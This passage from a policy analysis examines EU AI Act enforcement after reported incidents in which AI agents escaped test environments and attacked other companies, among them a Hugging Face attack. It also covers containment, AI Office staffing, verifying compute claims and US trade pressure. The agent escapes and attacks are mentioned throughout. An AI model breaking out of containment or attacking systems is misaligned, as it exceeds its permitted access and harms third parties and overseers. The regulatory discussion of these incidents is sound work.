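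Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about the incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August, so the reporting duty had some effect without the threat of a penalty.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports from the two companies but had learned of some cases from the press. This is consistent with the earlier RubyGems case, in which OpenAI filed no formal report. She also offered a less suspicious explanation, that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A heavier fine would not help much in such cases, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

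In October, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating them. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews article. The August questions covered the same subjects. She later said in Lisbon that the AI Office sent the two companies specific questions about the incidents only in early November, while it was still analysing their first answers.

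The new questions covered how many incidents there had been and which of them affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### A model that escapes before its release

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they read it as applying to models on the EU market and not to models that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who partly agreed. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

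The definition of a provider supports the lawyers' reading, since it refers to placing a model on the market. The Commission can point out that the systemic-risk duties begin before launch. A developer has to notify it during training about a model intended for sale in Europe, and signatories of the Code agree to test and secure models during development. But neither point settles how the law treats a model that the developer never meant to sell in Europe. The Code doesn't settle this either, because a voluntary document does not extend the scope of the law. Punto Informatico suggests that the official's broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

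Suppose the Californian developer from earlier sections tests a model that it plans to sell only in the United States, and an agent escapes. On the official's reading, the Act applies if the agent attacks a company in Lyon, but probably not if it attacks only a company in Ohio. An effect on the European market would then bring a developer under the law even if it had never offered the model there. This would extend the Act's legal reach, but that alone is not a Brussels effect.

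A containment requirement under the Act could still cause a Brussels effect, because a developer can hardly contain its tests for Europe alone. An agent that has broken out of a closed environment has already bypassed the limits on where it can connect, so blocking only European addresses would offer little protection. The developer would have to secure the whole test, which would protect the US as well as Europe. Containment is therefore one of the least divisible precautions that the Act could require.

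It is much harder to show that the Act has already changed how American laboratories run their tests. The answers to the November questions may describe new precautions, but the companies had other reasons to take them. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and Virkkunen said that several US states were also investigating. A laboratory that had just accidentally attacked another company would probably have improved its security with or without the Act. A measure that matched the details of the Commission's guidance, and that no American authority had requested, would be better evidence.

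### Whether the AI Office can check what companies declare

Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so no national authority can step in if the Office falls behind.

Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen said 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The safety group has about ten companies, so there are roughly four staff for each, and those staff also have other work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

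In November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA wrote an open letter to EU leaders with several researchers and members of the European Parliament. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the Commission to follow up its requests with the stronger powers where needed, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims, including claims about compute use. Pour Demain is behind both the letter and the staffing report, so the two criticisms are not independent of each other.

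Suppose a developer used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP but reported 9 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 line and outside the 30% margin of error the Commission accepts. At the rate assumed earlier, the unreported 4 × 10^24 operations would take about 2.8 million chip-hours, or ten thousand chips running for about twelve days. Could the AI Office detect the underreporting?

To check how much computing went into the model, the Office would need training logs, records of chip use or bills from a cloud company. Testing the model would not reveal the amount, and access to the weights would confirm P, the number of parameters in the Commission's formula, but not D, the number of training tokens. The Office can demand such records under Article 91, but it also needs staff who can tell whether they are complete.

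A developer would take a considerable risk by lying about its compute. A misleading answer is itself grounds for a fine, an employee might use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and the European Commission can designate a very capable model whatever its reported compute. Weak verification is therefore a greater problem for the 10^25 threshold than for the duties. If the Office relied mainly on designation to catch developers that undercount, capability rather than compute would in effect decide who has the duties. The Commission says on its page about these duties that the threshold is under review, so it may not want to spend much of its inspectors' time on small differences around 10^25.

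Before the letter, the Commission said that it had built the structures and skills it needs. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports it, a scientific panel that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio advises it, and the regulation on evaluations lets it appoint independent experts. But Virkkunen conceded to TVN24 that models have become so advanced that evaluating them is increasingly difficult and takes expertise and time.

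Formal powers may make up for some of the shortage. In March, when the AI Office could only request information, an official told MLex that the larger providers were hesitant to share it, even the training-data summary that the Act requires. More summaries were published after August, perhaps partly because of the new powers, but a public summary is far easier to check than a claim about compute or the result of a dangerous-capability test.

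### Opposition from Washington

In April 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to it, Bloomberg reported. The Commission still published the Code three months later, though the letter may have influenced the text. Most of the large American developers signed the Code.

In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies. He did not name the AI Act, but a large fine under it could easily lead to the same complaint.

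A threat of this kind can outweigh a fine. If the US government responded to the €1.5 billion fine above by adding one percentage point to tariffs on the roughly €500 billion of goods the EU sells to the United States each year, the increase would come to €5 billion a year, assuming trade stayed the same. That is more than three times the fine, and European exporters would bear part of it. The Commission would then have a reason to settle for a smaller fine or a promise to improve, whatever the merits of the case. Developers that expected this would take the Act less seriously.

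The EU has not always given in to such pressure. In the last week of July 2026, it fined large technology companies billions of euros, according to Fortune (2026). Those fines were not issued under the rules for general-purpose models, whose enforcement began only on 2 August, but they are fairly good evidence that the Commission will penalise powerful companies even when it expects political trouble. The AI Office has not yet shown the same willingness with a frontier developer.

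The Trump administration has also tried to limit AI laws at home. In December 2025 Trump used an executive order to direct the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law. California's law for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and Illinois passed its own in July 2026.

If the federal government removed these laws, the EU's rules would matter more to American developers. The three state laws, which set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, are another possible explanation for what developers do outside Europe. Removing them would change nothing in the United States for a developer with a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which they never covered. A developer with a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would lose its American duties but keep its European ones. If it still tested that model for all its customers, the Act would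 be a more plausible cause than it is now, although the company's own policy could also explain the testing.

### The EU's push for a global agreement

In November 2026, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the EU renewed its push for a global pact on AI. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report by Barbara Moens and Henry Foy, EU officials hoped that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress, but expected it to take time. Virkkunen said that Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

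Bradford's theory is about rules that spread without agreements of this kind. EU leaders' years of negotiating suggest that they do not expect market forces alone to spread the Act's duties worldwide, at least for the most serious risks. This does not show that the market has failed to spread them, since a government can sensibly pursue a treaty while its own law also influences companies abroad.

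An international pact and the Brussels effect would also cover different gaps. The EU's market gives it little leverage over a Chinese developer that earns nothing in Europe, or over an American one that tests a dangerous model but never offers it there. A pact could bind the governments that do have authority over those companies. But unlike the Brussels effect, it would need the consent of Washington and Beijing, and it might impose weaker duties than the Act or omit a compute threshold. A pact that adopted the 10^25 FLOP line would make it a worldwide standard by treaty.

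Virkkunen told TVN24 in October that countries that do not want to regulate AI will return to the question very soon, because without limits they risk very serious incidents. Her view that accidents will persuade other governments to regulate is closer to Crum's account, in which governments learn from experience, than to Bradford's.
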